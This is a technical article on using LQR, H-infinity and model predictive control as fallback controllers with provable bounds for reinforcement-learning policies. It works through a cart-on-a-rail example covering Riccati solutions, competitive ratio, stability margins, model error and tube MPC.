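# LQR and MPC as fallback controllers for reinforcement-learning policies under unknown disturbances

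## The tracking problem and the two controllers

A fallback controller has known worst-case behaviour and is used when a system cannot rely on its usual, better-performing controller. Fallbacks have become more important with reinforcement learning, which improves a control rule by trial and error, because the resulting controllers do very well under the conditions of their training and sometimes very badly outside them. The fallback is then usually one of two model-based designs, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) or model predictive control (MPC). Both start from equations for the system, which an engineer can combine with assumptions about an unknown disturbance to prove how far the system may stray when that disturbance acts on it.

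### The system model

The state x(t) is the list of numbers that describes the system at time step t, for a drone its position and velocity. The input u(t) is the quantity the controller sets, such as a thrust. A feedback law computes the input from the measured state, afresh at each step. Most of the theory uses a linear model:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t)

The matrix A maps the state to the next state when the input is zero, and B converts the input into a change of state. The disturbance w(t) is the part of the next state that the model and the input do not explain. The controller must choose the input u(t) before w(t) takes effect. In *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) let an adversary choose each w(t) in response to the controller's actions so far. Any guarantee must therefore hold for every sequence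 of disturbances within the assumed limits, however unlikely.

The example below is a cart on a rail. Its distance x from a mark, in metres, follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), so A and B both equal 1. The cost of each step is x² + 2u², which penalises distance from the mark and effort.

### LQR, MPC and the learned policy

LQR is the feedback law that minimises the total of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over time when there is no disturbance. The designer chooses the weights Q and R, and must also supply A and B. The resulting law is u(t) = −K x(t), where K is a fixed gain that the designer computes in advance from the Riccati equation. For the cart, K is 0.5, so each step removes half of the remaining distance. The closed-loop matrix F = A − BK, which multiplies the state at each step under LQR, is also 0.5.

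MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step. Starting from the current state, it uses the model to predict a limited number of steps ahead, finds the sequence of inputs that minimises the objective over that horizon, and applies only the first. Besides the model and the weights, it needs a horizon, a computer fast enough to solve the problem within each step, and any limits on states and inputs. MPC is usually preferred to LQR because of those limits. Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A view on learning robust goal-conditioned value functions* that LQR applies the same operation to the state whether or not a limit is near, and may respect the limits only in a small region. They add that constant replanning gives MPC some tolerance of a wrong model, though the risk of breaking a limit remains.

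A reinforcement-learning policy is a function from states to actions, usually a neural network. Training adjusts its parameters to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards commonly discounted. Training does not require the matrices A and B, but it does require a reward that expresses the task and a large number of trials on the real system or in a simulator.

Neither the objective nor the form of such a policy provides a worst-case bound. The objective is an average over training trajectories, so a gust that occurs in one trial out of ten thousand hardly changes it. The network also lacks an equivalent of the matrix that, for the gain K, determines how the loop behaves from every state. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control*, therefore treat the policy as a black box that may be close to optimal or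 arbitrarily poor, and they list biased training data, sparse rewards and erratic training among the causes of poor performance. On a simulated pole balanced on a cart, two trained policies had a lower control cost than LQR when the pole started nearly upright, but they became less stable as the starting angle grew. Learned policies can have guarantees, but designers have to build them in, for instance by restricting the network's structure. In the following pages, the baseline controller is an LQR or MPC design with a known worst-case bound.

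### A moving target as a disturbance

LQR as described drives the state to zero. Following a moving target y(t) looks like a different task, and a change of variable turns it into the same one. Let the state be the tracking error e(t) = x(t) − y(t). Leaving out physical pushes for the moment, substitution into the model gives

e(t+1) = A e(t) + B u(t) + [A y(t) − y(t+1)]

The term A y(t) − y(t+1) enters the error dynamics in the same place as the disturbance w(t) did in the original system. If an actual disturbance w̃(t) also acts on the system, the two add, and Yu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Competitive Control with Delayed Imperfect Information*, write the total as w(t) = w̃(t) + A y(t) − y(t+1). Tracking the target then means keeping the error near zero despite the disturbance w(t).

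The bracket measures how far the target departs from the path the system would take with no input, so a target that follows that path causes no disturbance. The cart stays put with no input, so any movement of the target acts as a disturbance. A target that advances one metre per step gives w = −1 at every step. LQR removes half of the error each step, so it settles two metres behind the target, where the one metre it removes matches the target's advance.

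If the path is known in advance, so is this disturbance. Karapetyan, Bolliger and colleagues (2023) study the harder case in *Online Linear Quadratic Tracking with Regret Guarantees*, where the controller receives x(t) and y(t) and must choose u(t) before it learns y(t+1). The unknown path is then an unknown disturbance, so the same equation describes a robot in the wind and a robot following a path revealed point by point, as in one of the experiments of Li and colleagues.

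### Three kinds of unknown disturbance

The symbol w(t) covers things that behave quite differently, and a guarantee proved for one of them may say nothing about another.

Wind on a drone is the standard example of a bounded additive push, one whose size stays below some number W wherever the drone is and whatever the controller does. Suppose each push on the cart is at most W metres. Once the effect of the cart's starting position has faded, LQR keeps the cart within 2W of the mark, because the remaining effects of the pushes add up to at most W(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2W.

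Model error has no such fixed bound W, because it can grow with the state and the input. The 2022 paper by Li and colleagues therefore replaces w(t) with an unknown function f(x, u) that is zero at the origin and grows at most in proportion to the state and the input. Suppose the cart's rail is slightly humped, so that at each step the cart also rolls away from the mark by 0.6 of its distance. Its distance from the mark then grows by a factor of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per step, and the fallback fails without any outside push. The earlier bound cannot guarantee safety here. The roll is at most 0.6 metres while the cart is within one metre of the mark, but a push of that size allows a deviation of 1.2 metres, which would take the cart outside that range. If the cart instead rolls by 0.3 of its distance, the same bound allows a deviation of only 0.6 metres, so the cart stays within range and is safe.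 Whether the fallback can handle model error depends on how fast that error grows compared with the strength of the feedback.

Conversely, a guarantee that the state returns to zero despite this sort of model error does not extend to a steady wind, which leaves the cart at rest away from zero.

An unknown reference path is mathematically an additive disturbance, and it is bounded if the target stays in a bounded region. But the bound can be far larger than anything the designer assumed for wind. A target that jumps from one end of a ten-metre rail to the other enters as a ten-metre disturbance. The guarantee also now applies to the error e, while the physical limits apply to the position x = e + y, so a cart can stay within half a metre of its target and still follow it off the end of the rail. Reference paths are often smooth, which helps. The excess cost of Karapetyan and colleagues' method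 grows at most in proportion to the path length, the total distance the target travels from step to step, so a target that soon comes to rest adds only a limited amount.

### Measures of stability and performance

A loop is asymptotically stable if, without disturbances, the state stays bounded and tends to zero from any starting point, regardless of cost. The cart under LQR is asymptotically stable because its distance halves at every step.

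Input-to-state stability extends this to a system under disturbance. Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues (2023), in *Input-to-State Stability in Probability*, give the standard condition:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest ‖w‖)

The first term bounds the effect of the starting state and decays over time. The second grows with the largest disturbance and is zero when there is none. For the cart, the condition is |x(t)| ≤ 0.5ᵗ |x(0)| + 2W. The condition is meaningful only if the disturbance is bounded, which rules out the Gaussian noise used in many textbook models. Culbertson and colleagues show that under such noise the probability of staying in any fixed bounded region forever is zero. For example, if each step has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a push that throws the system out of the region, the chance of staying inside for a thousand steps is about 37 per cent. They propose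 a weaker guarantee that holds with high probability over a finite time.

Regret and the competitive ratio both compare a controller's cost with that of a clairvoyant controller, which is computed as if all disturbances were known in advance. Regret is the difference between the two costs, and the competitive ratio is their worst-case quotient (Sabag, Lale and Hassibi, 2022, *Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control*). When the cart follows its steadily moving target, LQR trails by two metres and costs 6 per step, 4 for the error and 2 for the effort. The clairvoyant controller stays on the target, so it costs only the 2 for effort. LQR's regret is therefore 4 per step, and the ratio of the costs is 3. If the cart starts on its target, no sequence of disturbances gives a higher ratio, so 3 is also LQR's competitive ratio.

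The regret defined above, which is measured against the clairvoyant optimum, is called dynamic regret. Many papers instead report static regret, a less strict measure that compares the controller with the best fixed policy in some class. Yu and colleagues note that this policy's cost can be an order of magnitude higher than the clairvoyant optimum, so a controller with small static regret may still perform poorly. The ratio is infinite when the clairvoyant cost is zero and the actual cost is not. This happens if the cart is already on a motionless target and a false forecast makes it move.

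Low regret does not always imply stability either. *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a fixed linear system under fixed linear feedback, regret grows at most linearly with time if and only if the closed loop is asymptotically stable. The proof requires a cost that counts every deviation at full weight whenever it occurs, and discounting violates this condition. For example, a state that grows by 10 per cent a step has a finite total cost if each step counts half as much as the one before. The paper also constructs an unstable loop whose regret looks acceptable. Since reinforcement learning commonly maximises a discounted reward, a good training score is weak evidence of stability.

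For a controller that uses a learned component, consistency is the competitive ratio when that component is perfect, and robustness is the ratio however bad the component is. Lower is better for both. The terms come from the study of online algorithms. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024) uses the example of a skier who must decide each day whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how long the season will last. With no forecast, the best deterministic rule has a ratio of 2. A rule that gives a forecast half weight has consistency 1.5 and robustness 3, so it does better than the no-forecast rule if the forecast is perfect but can do worse if it is wrong. For the cart, LQR alone uses no forecast, so its consistency and robustness are the same, at 3. Papers define the terms slightly differently, as *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions*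 (2020) warns, so their figures are not always comparable.

### Trust in a forecast and trust in a policy

A learned component can be a forecast of future disturbances or a whole policy that outputs actions, and errors in the two cause different kinds of damage.

In *Predictive Linear Online Tracking for Unknown Targets*, Tsiamis, Karapetyan and colleagues (2024) write the clairvoyant controller as LQR feedback on the tracking error plus a feedforward term, a correction computed from the target's future path. The gain K is known and the error is measured, so only the future path is missing. Their method learns the target's motion from its past positions and uses predictions in place of the missing values. The weight on each prediction shrinks geometrically with how far ahead it is, so the near future matters most. For the cart, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on.

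Full trust in a correct forecast removes the cart's two-metre lag. If the forecast has the target retreating by one metre per step when it is actually advancing by one metre, the lag doubles to four metres and the cost per step rises from 6 to 18, nine times the clairvoyant cost. Worse forecasts can raise the cost without limit, so full trust has consistency 1 but no finite robustness. The feedback −K e(t) still applies and F remains 0.5, so a bounded forecast error acts as another bounded disturbance and the cart stays stable.

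A learned policy with sole control replaces the feedback law −K e(t). If the policy outputs +0.2e in a region that training hardly covered, where LQR would output −0.5e, the error is multiplied by 1.2 at each step. This growth needs no disturbance, and it is hard to notice at first because the action is small whenever the error is small. As with model error, the policy's mistake changes the state, which in turn makes the next mistake larger. Partial trust in a policy partly changes the feedback law, so the stability of F alone no longer determines whether the combined loop is stable.

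The forecast is safer than a policy only if it stays outside the feedback loop. Li and colleagues (2021) assume that the whole sequence of predictions is bounded and fixed at the start, and Tsiamis and colleagues predict from the target's positions alone. If a forecaster also used the cart's state as an input, its forecast would become feedback, and its errors could grow with the state, as a policy's can.

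## The LQR fallback and what the Riccati solution guarantees

The LQR gain K is computed from a matrix P that solves the Riccati equation. P also gives the cost of returning to the target from any state, a proof that the closed loop is stable, and the extra cost of not knowing the disturbance in advance. All three depend on the model being right.

### Deriving P and K

The derivation works backwards from the end of the task. Suppose the cheapest possible cost from step t+1 onwards, with no disturbance, is xᵀP′x for some symmetric matrix P′. The cheapest cost from step t is then the smallest value, over all inputs u, of

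xᵀQx + uᵀRu + (Ax + Bu)ᵀP′(Ax + Bu)

This is a quadratic function of u. Its derivative is zero at

u = −(R + BᵀP′B)⁻¹BᵀP′A x

and substituting this input back gives xᵀPx, where

P = Q + AᵀP′A − AᵀP′B(R + BᵀP′B)⁻¹BᵀP′A

The first term is the cost of the present state, the second is the later cost if the controller does nothing now, and the third is the reduction in total cost from acting now. Each repetition of the calculation adds one step to the horizon. P converges to a fixed value if some linear feedback can stabilise the system and if Q and R put a positive cost on every deviation and every input. At that value P′ = P, and the formula becomes the discrete algebraic Riccati equation. The gain is then K = (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA, and the closed-loop matrix is F = A − BK.

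From here on the cart's cost is x² + u², so effort counts half as much as before. The formula becomes P = 1 + P′/(1 + P′). Iterating from P′ = 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615, and the values settle at P = 1.618. The gain is K = P/(1 + P) = 0.618, and F = 0.382. The total cost of returning the cart from one metre away is 1.618.

A random disturbance with zero mean, independent from one step to the next, adds to the cost but does not change the best input. *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) restates the classical result that LQR is then optimal among all controllers without advance information, linear or not, and that its average cost per step is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of PW. Here W is the covariance matrix of the disturbance. For the cart, this cost is 1.618 times the variance. A learned policy can therefore improve on LQR only if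 these conditions fail, for instance because the disturbance has a pattern or the model is wrong.

### From P to a bound on the state

The Riccati equation can also take the form

P = Q + KᵀRK + FᵀPF

Without a disturbance, then, the quantity xᵀPx falls at every step by exactly the cost of that step. That cost is always at least some fixed fraction μ of xᵀPx, so xᵀPx shrinks at least by the factor 1 − μ each time. Converting back to ordinary distance gives

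‖F^t‖ ≤ Cρ^t

with ρ = √(1 − μ) and C the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of P. For the cart, C is 1 and ρ is 0.382.

With a disturbance, applying the model t times gives

x(t) = F^t x(0) + w(t−1) + F w(t−2) + … + F^(t−1) w(0)

If no push is larger than W, the terms after the first form a geometric series, so

‖x(t)‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x(0)‖ + CW/(1 − ρ)

This is input-to-state stability with explicit constants. The cart ends up within 1.618W of its mark.

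The constant C is easy to overlook because it is 1 for the cart. Take a loop with two state variables in which each variable halves at every step, but the first also receives ten times the second:

F = [0.5 10; 0 0.5]

A steady push of size W on the second variable moves the first by 40W, even though the eigenvalues of F, both 0.5, suggest a bound of 2W. The eigenvalues alone are therefore not enough to bound the state. With ρ = 0.75, the smallest valid C is about 18, and the formula gives a bound of 71W, which allows for the 40W movement. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) uses this smallest C to measure the loop's transient response.

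### The excess cost over the clairvoyant optimum

The clairvoyant controller adds a correction for present and future pushes to the LQR input:

u(t) = −K x(t) − (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹Bᵀψ(t), where ψ(t) = P w(t) + FᵀP w(t+1) + (Fᵀ)²P w(t+2) + …

LQR leaves out the correction. The omission costs, over the whole task,

LQR cost − clairvoyant cost = Σ ψ(t)ᵀHψ(t), with H = B(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹Bᵀ

The identity is exact if the total cost includes a terminal cost of xᵀPx. Yu and colleagues prove it by backward induction in their paper on delayed information, but a shorter argument shows why it holds. Suppose a controller departs from the clairvoyant input by δ at one step and the clairvoyant controller takes over afterwards. The clairvoyant input minimizes a quadratic function of u, so the departure adds δᵀ(R + BᵀPB)δ to the total cost, whatever the state. Summing these additions over all steps gives the total excess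 cost, and for LQR each term equals ψᵀHψ. The starting state does not appear in the sum, so the excess is entirely due to the disturbance. The same calculation gives the excess cost of any other departure from the clairvoyant input, including one caused by a wrong forecast.

Two further steps turn the identity into a constant competitive ratio. The first bounds the excess. Each ψ(t) is a sum of disturbances with geometrically shrinking weights, so the total excess is at most a constant times Σ‖w‖².

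The second concerns the clairvoyant cost, which Li and colleagues bound from below in their 2021 paper. Even a controller that knows the disturbances in advance must satisfy w(t) = x(t+1) − Ax(t) − Bu(t). Every disturbance therefore shows up in the state or the input, and the cost function penalizes both. The clairvoyant cost is thus at least another constant times Σ‖w‖², and dividing one bound by the other gives a ratio that doesn't depend on the disturbance or the length of the task.

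For the cart this argument gives a ratio of at most 14.1. The formula of Yu and colleagues,

1 + ‖H‖ / λmin(P⁻¹ − FP⁻¹Fᵀ − H)

where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue, gives 3.618. A steady push w reaches this value. LQR holds the cart where the feedback exactly balances the push, at an offset of 1.618w with an input of −w, so each step costs 2.618w² + w² = 3.618w². The clairvoyant controller applies the same −w but started in time to keep the cart on its mark, and it costs w². The identity agrees: ψ is 2.618w and H is 0.382, which makes the excess 2.618w² per step.

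A constant ratio can still be large. If the cart's state doubles at each step without control (A = 2), the ratio is 18.9. A very small penalty on control effort also raises it. With R = 0.01 in place of 1, LQR's cost under a steady push falls from 3.618w² to 1.03w², but the clairvoyant cost falls to 0.01w², so the ratio rises to 103 even though LQR performs better in absolute terms. A designer who needs a limit on actual cost or distance should use the state bound, since the competitive ratio alone limits neither.

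### Removing a steady offset

LQR leaves an offset under a constant disturbance because its input is zero whenever the error is zero. Removing the offset requires another source of input to balance the disturbance.

Integral action is the usual remedy. The controller keeps a running sum of the error, z(t+1) = z(t) + x(t), and adds a multiple of it to the input:

u(t) = −0.618 x(t) − k z(t)

If the loop settles, z stops changing, which requires x to be zero. The offset therefore disappears even if the true input strength differs from the modelled one, provided the loop stays stable. For the cart, any k between 0 and 0.618 keeps the loop stable. The designer can also add z to the state and compute both gains from the Riccati equation.

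A disturbance estimate works in a similar way. After each step the controller can work out the last push from the model, as x(t) − x(t−1) − u(t−1), and subtract it from the next input. The error then follows

x(t+1) = 0.382 x(t) + w(t) − w(t−1)

so only changes in the push affect the cart. The lag behind a target moving at constant speed disappears as well. If the target accelerates steadily, the push grows by the same amount s each step and an offset of 1.618s remains.

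The correction raises the worst-case bound on the cart's distance from its mark from 1.618W under plain LQR to 2W. The cart reaches 2W when the wind blows one way at strength W for a long time and then reverses, because the controller is still compensating for the old wind. The correction does even more harm when the pushes are random, because the last push doesn't help predict the next. The average cost per step then rises from 1.618 to 4.236 times the variance. A gentler correction that averages over several past pushes reacts less to noise but takes longer to remove the offset.

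### H-infinity control

H-infinity control designs directly for the worst disturbance. Li and colleagues mention it in their 2022 paper as an alternative to LQR for the model-based part of a combined controller. The designer looks for the smallest number γ² such that, from a start at zero,

total cost ≤ γ² Σ‖w(t)‖²

for every disturbance sequence. The calculation treats control as a game in which the controller picks u to lower the cost, and an opponent picks w to raise it but is charged γ²‖w‖² for each push. Dynamic programming again gives a Riccati equation, now with an extra term for the opponent. For the cart it is

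P = 1 + P/(1 + (1 − 1/γ²)P)

and the solution is valid only while P does not exceed γ². The smallest possible γ² is 2, where P is 2 and the gain is 1. The controller then removes the whole error at every step, so the cart is always exactly one push away from its mark.

The table gives the cart's long-run cost per step in multiples of w² (or of the variance, for the random push). These values come from solving the scalar model directly.

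| Controller | Steady push | Push that reverses every step | Independent random push |
|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 3.62 | 0.72 | 1.62 |
| LQR with estimate of last push | 1.00 | 5.68 | 4.24 |
| H-infinity | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Clairvoyant | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

H-infinity control has the lowest worst-case cost for a given amount of disturbance, 2 against LQR's 3.62. But its cost is higher than LQR's under random pushes and nearly three times LQR's under reversing ones. Its competitive ratio is also worse, because its cost under a reversing push is ten times the clairvoyant optimum, while LQR's is 3.62 times the optimum in every column. H-infinity suits a fallback that must keep the effect of a disturbance within an absolute limit, and LQR is better if most disturbances resemble noise.

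A controller that resists pushes does not necessarily tolerate errors in the model. The H-infinity gain keeps the cart stable if the true input strength is between 0 and 2 times the modelled value. LQR, with its lower gain, tolerates larger errors.

### When the model is wrong

Let b be the cart's true input strength, which the designer believed to be 1. Under LQR the error follows

x(t+1) = (1 − 0.618b) x(t) + w(t)

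and the loop is stable for b between 0 and 3.24. A motor at a third of its rated strength only makes the return slower. A motor wired backwards makes b negative, and each correction then drives the cart further away.

The system is stable over this whole range, but the 1.618W bound does not hold throughout it. At b = 3 the cart overshoots its target at every step, and a push that reverses with each overshoot drives it 6.9W away. At b = 0.1 the feedback is so weak that a steady push moves the cart 16W. A useful guarantee therefore needs a range for b as well as a limit on the push.

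The range also depends on how unstable the system is without control. If A is 2, the LQR gain is 1.618 and F is again 0.382, but b must lie between 0.62 and 1.85. With a motor at half its rated strength, the controller still stabilizes the ordinary cart but not this system.

Errors in A work the same way. The humped rail of the earlier example, which rolls the cart away by 0.6 of its distance, defeated the gain of 0.5. With the new gain the factor is 0.382 + 0.6 = 0.982, so the loop is just stable, but the bound under a push is now 55W. More generally, suppose the model error takes the form that Li and colleagues assume in 2022, with a slope of at most L. Adding its effect to the earlier geometric series shows that the loop remains stable if

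ρ + C·L < 1

The condition allows any L below 0.618 for the cart, but only L below 0.014 for the two-variable loop above, where C is about 18. It is only moderately cautious, because an error of 0.025 in the zero entry of F is enough to bring that loop to the edge of instability. Transient growth therefore weakens the guarantee in two ways, by increasing the effect of pushes and by reducing the tolerance for model error.

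### Gain and phase margins

Engineers measure this kind of tolerance with two margins. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the true input strength can differ from the modelled strength before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, measured in degrees of an oscillation's cycle.

Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and Phase Margin for Multiloop LQG Regulators*, showed that continuous-time LQR has large stability margins for any system. The gain of each input can vary from half its modelled value upwards with no upper limit, and the phase margin is at least 60 degrees. With several inputs, these margins hold for simultaneous changes in all of them if the matrix R is diagonal.

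For a single input, these margins follow from the geometry of the loop's response. Let L(ω) now be that response, as a complex number, to an oscillation of frequency ω. The loop is on the edge of instability when L(ω) equals −1. The continuous-time Riccati equation implies |1 + L(ω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency, so L(ω) never enters the circle of radius 1 centered on −1. Changing the input strength by a factor k moves the critical point to −1/k, which stays inside the circle for every k above one half. The points on the circle with magnitude 1 are 60 degrees from −1, measured from the origin, so the phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

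A digital controller holds each input until the next step, which weakens the result. The inequality becomes |1 + L(ω)|² ≥ R/(R + BᵀPB), so the circle is smaller and the upper gain limit is finite (3.24 for the cart). The cart's phase margin is 72 degrees. The cart oscillates most readily with a period of ten steps, or 36 degrees per step, so the phase lag from a two-step delay equals the whole margin. If the controller treats measurements two steps old as current, the cart swings back and forth indefinitely.

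A controller that accounts for the delay can do better. Yu and colleagues' controller estimates the current state from the old measurement and the inputs applied since, assuming no disturbances in between. If the uncontrolled system is stable, the competitive ratio then stays below a limit that does not depend on the delay. If it is unstable, their bound grows exponentially with the number of delay steps.

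All of these margins assume that the controller measures the whole state. Often it measures only part, as when a drone has a position sensor and must estimate its velocity. The standard solution, called LQG, applies the LQR gain to the state estimate from a Kalman filter, which is the best estimator under Gaussian noise. Doyle's *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978) shows that LQG has no guaranteed margins by constructing a system with two state variables and one sensor for which they are arbitrarily small.

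In his example the controller gain is f·[1 1] and both entries of the estimator gain have size d. The loop is unstable if the true input gain exceeds the modelled one by more than a fraction 1/(fd). With f and d both equal to 10, an excess of 1 per cent is enough. The designer arrives at such values by weighting the state heavily and assuming strong disturbances and an accurate sensor, neither of which is obviously risky. Not every LQG loop is this fragile, but LQR theory does not guarantee the margins of a fallback with an estimator, so the designer has to calculate them for the complete loop.

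### LQR from an estimated model

A and B often come from data. The simplest approach, called certainty equivalence, is to fit a model, solve the Riccati equation as if the fit were exact, and use the resulting gain.

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, warn that designing an LQR controller from a fitted model as if the model were exact can produce an unstable loop. This happened frequently in their simulated example, even with plentiful data. Their alternative also estimates how far the fitted model may be from the true system, then designs a controller that stabilizes every system within that distance. With N independent experiments, the model error shrinks like 1/√N, and so does the robust controller's extra cost compared with LQR designed from the true model.

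Mania and colleagues showed that certainty equivalence does better than the robust design once the model is good. If ε is the error in A and B, the excess cost of certainty equivalence is proportional to ε² and so falls like 1/N, while that of the robust design is proportional to ε. For the cart, overestimating B by 10 per cent lowers the gain to 0.591 and raises the average cost under random pushes by 0.14 per cent. Overestimating B by 20 per cent raises the cost by 0.54 per cent, about four times as much, which is consistent with the ε² scaling. Both increases are small because the original K minimises the cost, and small changes around a minimum have almost no effect.

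The faster rate holds only under a much stricter condition on ε. Mania and colleagues stress that certainty equivalence needs a far smaller error than the robust design before it is guaranteed to stabilise the system, and they recommend a robust design when the uncertainty is moderate. That advice suits a fallback, for which a small chance of instability matters more than a slightly higher average cost.

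Neither theorem gives numbers an engineer could use directly. For the cart, the general theorem of Mania and colleagues requires an error in P below about 0.0009, although the 10 per cent error in B above changes P by 0.08 and does almost no harm. The error bound of Dean and colleagues also has large constants. For one state and one input, with test inputs as strong as the noise, it requires about half a million experiments to ensure with 95 per cent probability that the estimate of B is within 0.1 of the true value. The theorems show how the error falls with more data. To estimate the size of the error, Dean and colleagues suggest the bootstrap, which refits the model to many simulated data sets and measures how much the estimates vary. A guarantee based on the bootstrap holds with a stated probability, and only if the system still behaves as it did during the experiments.

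### Where linear feedback stops working

The guarantees so far assume that the actuator can deliver any input the formula gives. If the cart starts within 1.618W of the mark, it stays there and the input never exceeds 0.618 × 1.618W = W, so an actuator that can match the largest push is enough. At ten metres, the formula gives an input of 6.18. An actuator limited to 1 still returns the undisturbed cart, but more slowly. It cannot bring back the system with A = 2 from a distance greater than 1, because the state then grows even under the largest input. The gain K contains no information about that boundary, so a monitor that hands control to LQR must be given it separately.

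Hard limits on the state are also difficult for LQR, because a high entry in Q penalizes large deviations but does not prevent them. The designer can check whether the bound CW/(1 − ρ) fits inside the permitted region. If it does not, MPC is the better choice.

In a strongly nonlinear system, the linear model becomes less accurate as the state moves away from the target. For a pole balanced on a cart, the model replaces sin θ with θ, the angle from upright in radians. The slope of the error is 1 − cos θ, which grows from 0.12 at 29 degrees to 0.46 at 57 degrees. The condition ρ + C·L < 1 may therefore hold near upright and fail further out. An LQR guarantee for such a system covers only a region around the target, and it applies only if the disturbance cannot push the state out of that region.

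## The MPC fallback and how it keeps constraints

MPC includes the state and input limits in the optimization problem it solves at every step. With a few additions to that problem, an engineer can prove that the system never breaks its limits as long as the disturbance stays within an assumed bound.

### One step of MPC

At time t the controller measures the state x(t) and chooses inputs u₀, …, u_{N−1} to minimise

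Σ (xᵢᵀQxᵢ + uᵢᵀRuᵢ) + x_NᵀPx_N, with the sum running from i = 0 to N − 1

subject to x₀ = x(t), xᵢ₊₁ = Axᵢ + Buᵢ and the limits on every xᵢ and uᵢ. It applies only u₀ and solves the problem again at the next step. The prediction leaves out w, which amounts to forecasting a disturbance of zero. A push affects the plan only afterwards, through the next measured state.

The last term, the terminal cost, represents the cost of everything after the horizon of N steps. If P is the solution of the Riccati equation and no limit affects the plan, MPC returns the LQR input. The last input in the plan solves the one-step problem that produced the LQR gain, so it equals −Kx and the minimum cost is again xᵀPx. The same calculation then applies one step earlier, and so on back to u₀ = −Kx(t). The result is the same for any horizon, even N = 1.

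Without the terminal cost, the controller's gain depends strongly on the horizon. On the cart with cost x² + u², a one-step horizon gives an input of zero, because the cost includes the input but not the state it produces. Two steps give a gain of 0.5 and three steps a gain of 0.6, compared with 0.618 for LQR. On the system with A = 2, a two-step horizon gives a gain of 1, which stops the state from growing but does not shrink it.

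Suppose the cart's input is now limited to 0.5 and its distance from the mark to 1. At a distance of 1, LQR would apply −0.618 and MPC applies −0.5. Clipping the LQR input also gives −0.5, so MPC has no advantage here. MPC does have an advantage when the controller must act now to avoid breaking a limit several steps later.

### Terminal sets and recursive feasibility

An MPC controller with too short a horizon can reach a state where its constraints cannot be met, even without a disturbance. Suppose a vehicle is 10 metres from a wall and moving at 4 metres per step, and its brakes can reduce that speed by 1 at each step. If it starts braking at once, it covers 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres and stops just at the wall. With a two-step horizon, the controller predicts only 8 metres of travel at the present speed, so the constraint does not yet require braking. If the vehicle keeps its speed, the wall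 is 6 metres away one step later, and even full braking takes the vehicle 7 metres in the next two steps. The controller's optimization problem then has no solution.

Recursive feasibility means that if the MPC problem has a solution now, it will also have one at the next step. Lawrence and colleagues explain that MPC loses this guarantee when the designer cuts off the objective at the horizon and leaves out the LQR solution that describes what happens afterward.

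The usual remedy is to require the plan to end in a terminal set, a region where LQR respects all the limits and keeps the system inside. For the cart, this region is |x| ≤ 0.809, where the LQR input stays within 0.5 and each step brings the cart closer to the mark.

The proof of recursive feasibility constructs a solution for the next step by dropping the first input of the present plan and adding the LQR input at the end. Without a disturbance, the system is exactly where the plan predicted, so the remaining inputs still respect the limits, and the added input keeps the state in the terminal set. The cost of this shifted plan is the old optimal cost minus the cost of the step just taken, because x_NᵀPx_N already included the cost of the added step. The new optimal cost cannot be higher than that of the shifted plan, so the optimal cost falls at every step by at least the cost of that step,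 and the state tends to zero.

If the MPC problem has a solution at a given state, that state belongs to the fallback's recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system within its limits. A longer horizon never shrinks the set of solvable states. Predictive safety filters, covered later, also test whether the problem has a solution to decide whether a learned action is acceptable.

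### Tube MPC

A disturbance invalidates the proof because the system no longer reaches the state the plan predicted. Ideally, the controller would optimise over feedback laws, which specify an input for every possible later state, but this is usually far too hard to compute. Tube MPC instead fixes the feedback law in advance and optimises only a plan. Mayne, Seron and Raković (2005) put this method into a widely used form in *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*.

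The plan concerns a nominal system without disturbance, z(t+1) = A z(t) + B v(t). The real input is

u(t) = v(t) − K(x(t) − z(t))

Subtracting the nominal system from the real one shows that the deviation e = x − z follows e(t+1) = F e(t) + w(t). This equation doesn't depend on the plan, so the designer can compute the range of e before the system runs. *System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) gives this range as the sum of the sets Fʲ𝒲 over all j, where 𝒲 is the set of possible disturbances. The real state then stays in a tube of that shape around the plan, and the controller tightens the limits on the plan by the width of the tube.

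For the cart, the radius of the tube is the LQR bound of 1.618W, which is 0.162 for pushes of at most 0.1. The nominal position must therefore stay within 1 − 0.162 = 0.838. The feedback may use up to 0.1 of the 0.5 input limit to counter the pushes, which leaves 0.4 for the plan. The terminal set shrinks to |z| ≤ 0.647, where the LQR input is at most 0.4.

Mayne and colleagues also let the optimiser choose where the nominal plan starts, as long as the measured state lies in the tube around it. If the cart is at 1, its limit, the plan must start at 0.838. The plan's first input is −0.4 and the feedback adds −0.1, which would move the cart to 0.5 without the push. With the push, it ends up between 0.4 and 0.6. The nominal position is then 0.438, and the tube around it reaches exactly to 0.6.

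Larger pushes quickly use up the room for planning:

| Largest push | Tube radius | Position limit for the plan | Input limit for the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.162 | 0.838 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.809 | 0.191 | 0 |

With pushes of 0.5, the feedback needs the whole input, so the nominal position cannot move. The only plan that ends in the terminal set then stays at zero throughout. This reduces the controller to LQR, with a guarantee for starting positions within 0.809. With pushes above 0.5, the design has no solution.

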